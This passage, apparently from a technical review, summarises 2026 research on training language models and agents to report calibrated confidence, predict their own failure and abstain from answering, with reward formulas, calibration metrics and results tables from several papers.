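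The clearest evidence of errors moving to low confidence comes from *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses the same reward as Damani and colleagues, 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. On factual questions, accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%, while ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of errors with confidence above 70%, the paper's most overconfident group, fell from 88.6% before training to 3.9% afterwards. The number of such errors per 100 questions fell from about 58 to between two and three.

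The paper also reports that the share of "epistemic" errors fell from 92.4% to 34.9%. It defines these in one place as errors made with confidence above 50%, and in another by an AI judge's reading of the reasoning, so the percentages may not be the share of errors made above 50% confidence.

Reporting low confidence on every answer would also have removed most confident errors, since almost two thirds of the answers were wrong. But reporting 36% every time would give a Brier score of 0.23, and the trained model had a lower, better score of 0.166. Its confidence must therefore have separated right answers from wrong ones to a useful degree.

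Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker of uncertainty while it was still reasoning, so that a system could look up missing facts before the model settled on an answer. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without it and none with it. Writing the marker pays when

$$3.5p > 5p - 2(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p < \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 57\%.$$

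Across six question sets, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59% after training. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but much of that gain may come from better formatting, since the share of replies with a readable answer line rose from 59% to almost 100%. In a separate test, a probe of the model's activations selected which marked answers needed a search for more facts. It caught 576 of 653 errors, compared with 128 of 848 before training.

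### Agents that predict their own failure

An agent needs a different training target because a sensible action can be part of an attempt that later fails. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trains an agent to estimate, at every step, the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, and applies the squared penalty to the difference between that estimate and the final outcome. The tasks are simulated household chores (ALFWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop).

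One set of experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded attempts. An agent that is still working after many steps is more likely to fail, so the step number can make the model's confidence look better than it is. The table therefore includes a predictor that uses only the step number and the length of the reply.

| AUROC for final success | Before training | After training | Step number and length alone | After training, with their effect removed |
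|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

In two of the three simulations, the step count predicted success better than the trained agent's confidence did. But the agent had learned something beyond the step count, most clearly in WebShop.

The exact form of the reward made little difference. On WebShop, six versions gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, with overlapping intervals. One version penalised the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, which makes it best to report either 0% or 100%. Its good AUROC shows that a model can learn to rank attempts well even when the reward favours badly calibrated numbers.

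Other experiments trained the agent while it acted in ALFWorld. ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for an agent trained only to use the right format. One version gave successes and failures equal total weight among several attempts at the same task. With this weighting, if one attempt in six succeeds, an agent that cannot tell the attempts apart does best to report 50%, although its true chance of success is 17%. This version ranked attempts about as well as the others, but equal weighting is a poor choice when the reported probabilities need to be accurate.

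The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and it could often predict these failures from the first step. It was much worse at distinguishing a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Its confidence is therefore more useful for deciding which tasks to hand over at the start than for deciding when to interrupt an attempt. This is consistent with Kaddour and colleagues' finding that coding agents' confidence fell during both successful and failed runs.

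### Training to abstain

A model can also learn to say "I don't know" without stating a probability. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k*. Answering pays when

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

With *k* = 1, a model should answer when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. The insurer's 80% threshold corresponds to *k* = 4.

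A model trained with this reward learns whether an answer falls above or below one threshold, but not how far. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward that made answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, then asked it to answer every question and state its confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for the model trained with the calibration reward.

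Trained models may not follow the intended threshold either. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested TruthRL, a training method that gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They set the reward for abstaining at −0.5, 0 or +0.5, so that answering and abstaining had the same expected reward when the chance of being right was 25%, 50% or 75%, respectively. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, coverage (the share of questions answered) changed by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases. A company could not reliably make its system more cautious by retraining it with a different abstention reward.

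Part of the difficulty may come from how training compares replies. Many methods score each reply relative to the others for the same question. If every reply gives an answer, a larger penalty for answering lowers all the scores equally, so the model can learn from the penalty only when some replies abstain. Saturation could hinder calibration rewards in a similar way, because if every reply states 95% confidence, training has no lower report to reinforce.

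Zhang and colleagues also tested whether abstention training improves the choice of which questions to decline. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it corrects a net five of those errors and declines 30 questions, 25 of which it originally got wrong. Ten errors then remain among 70 answers. Better answering accounts for five of the 30 errors removed, and good abstention accounts for the other 25.

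Of the questions that TruthRL declined, the original model had got an average of 84.3% wrong. When a threshold on semantic entropy (variation in meaning between samples) was used to decide which questions the original model declined, the figure was 84.6% at the same coverage. TruthRL made fewer errors mainly because it had learned to answer better.

The researchers therefore trained models only for accuracy and left abstention to a probe with an adjustable threshold. At the same coverage, this gave an error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's on average and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Accuracy training often made the models' own confidence signals worse at ranking answers, especially in Llama 3.1, so the researchers had to refit the probe afterwards.

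In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) also found better results with a separate selector. They compared three approaches using Qwen3-14B: reinforcement learning to answer or abstain, a calibrated filter based on the original model's own judgement of whether its answer was true, and a selector trained on 8,000 of the model's answers, each labelled right or wrong. The table shows TriviaQA scores averaged over required success rates of 65% and 85%. A score is positive only if answering does better than always abstaining.

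| Method | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the required rate | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Best version of reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |

On average, the selector answered more questions than the filter and had a lower error rate. It scored higher than the filter in all three training runs. Reinforcement learning results varied too much between runs to show whether any version helped.

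Even the selector lost many right answers. Per 100 questions, the original model gave about 45 right answers and 34 wrong ones, while the selector let through 26 right answers and between four and five wrong ones.

The researchers then applied the same selector and thresholds to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. The selector's average score was −0.012, lower than if it had abstained on every question. When answers needed a 65% chance of being right, only 54% of those it accepted were right. When they needed an 85% chance, only 66% were.

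The ranking transferred better than the calibration. The selector's AUROC fell only from 0.852 on TriviaQA to 0.787 on NQ-Open, so labelled NQ-Open questions might allow a better threshold. They might not help much, however, because accuracy was only 66% on the most confident 4.3% of all questions, barely above the lower requirement of 65%.

Some apparent errors also came from the grading, which required an exact match with a listed answer. A person reviewed 75 of the NQ-Open replies with help from ChatGPT and accepted 19 that the automatic grader had marked wrong. Correcting these raised the selector's score to −0.004, with an interval that includes zero. On this set, the selector may therefore be slightly better or slightly worse than a system that never answers.
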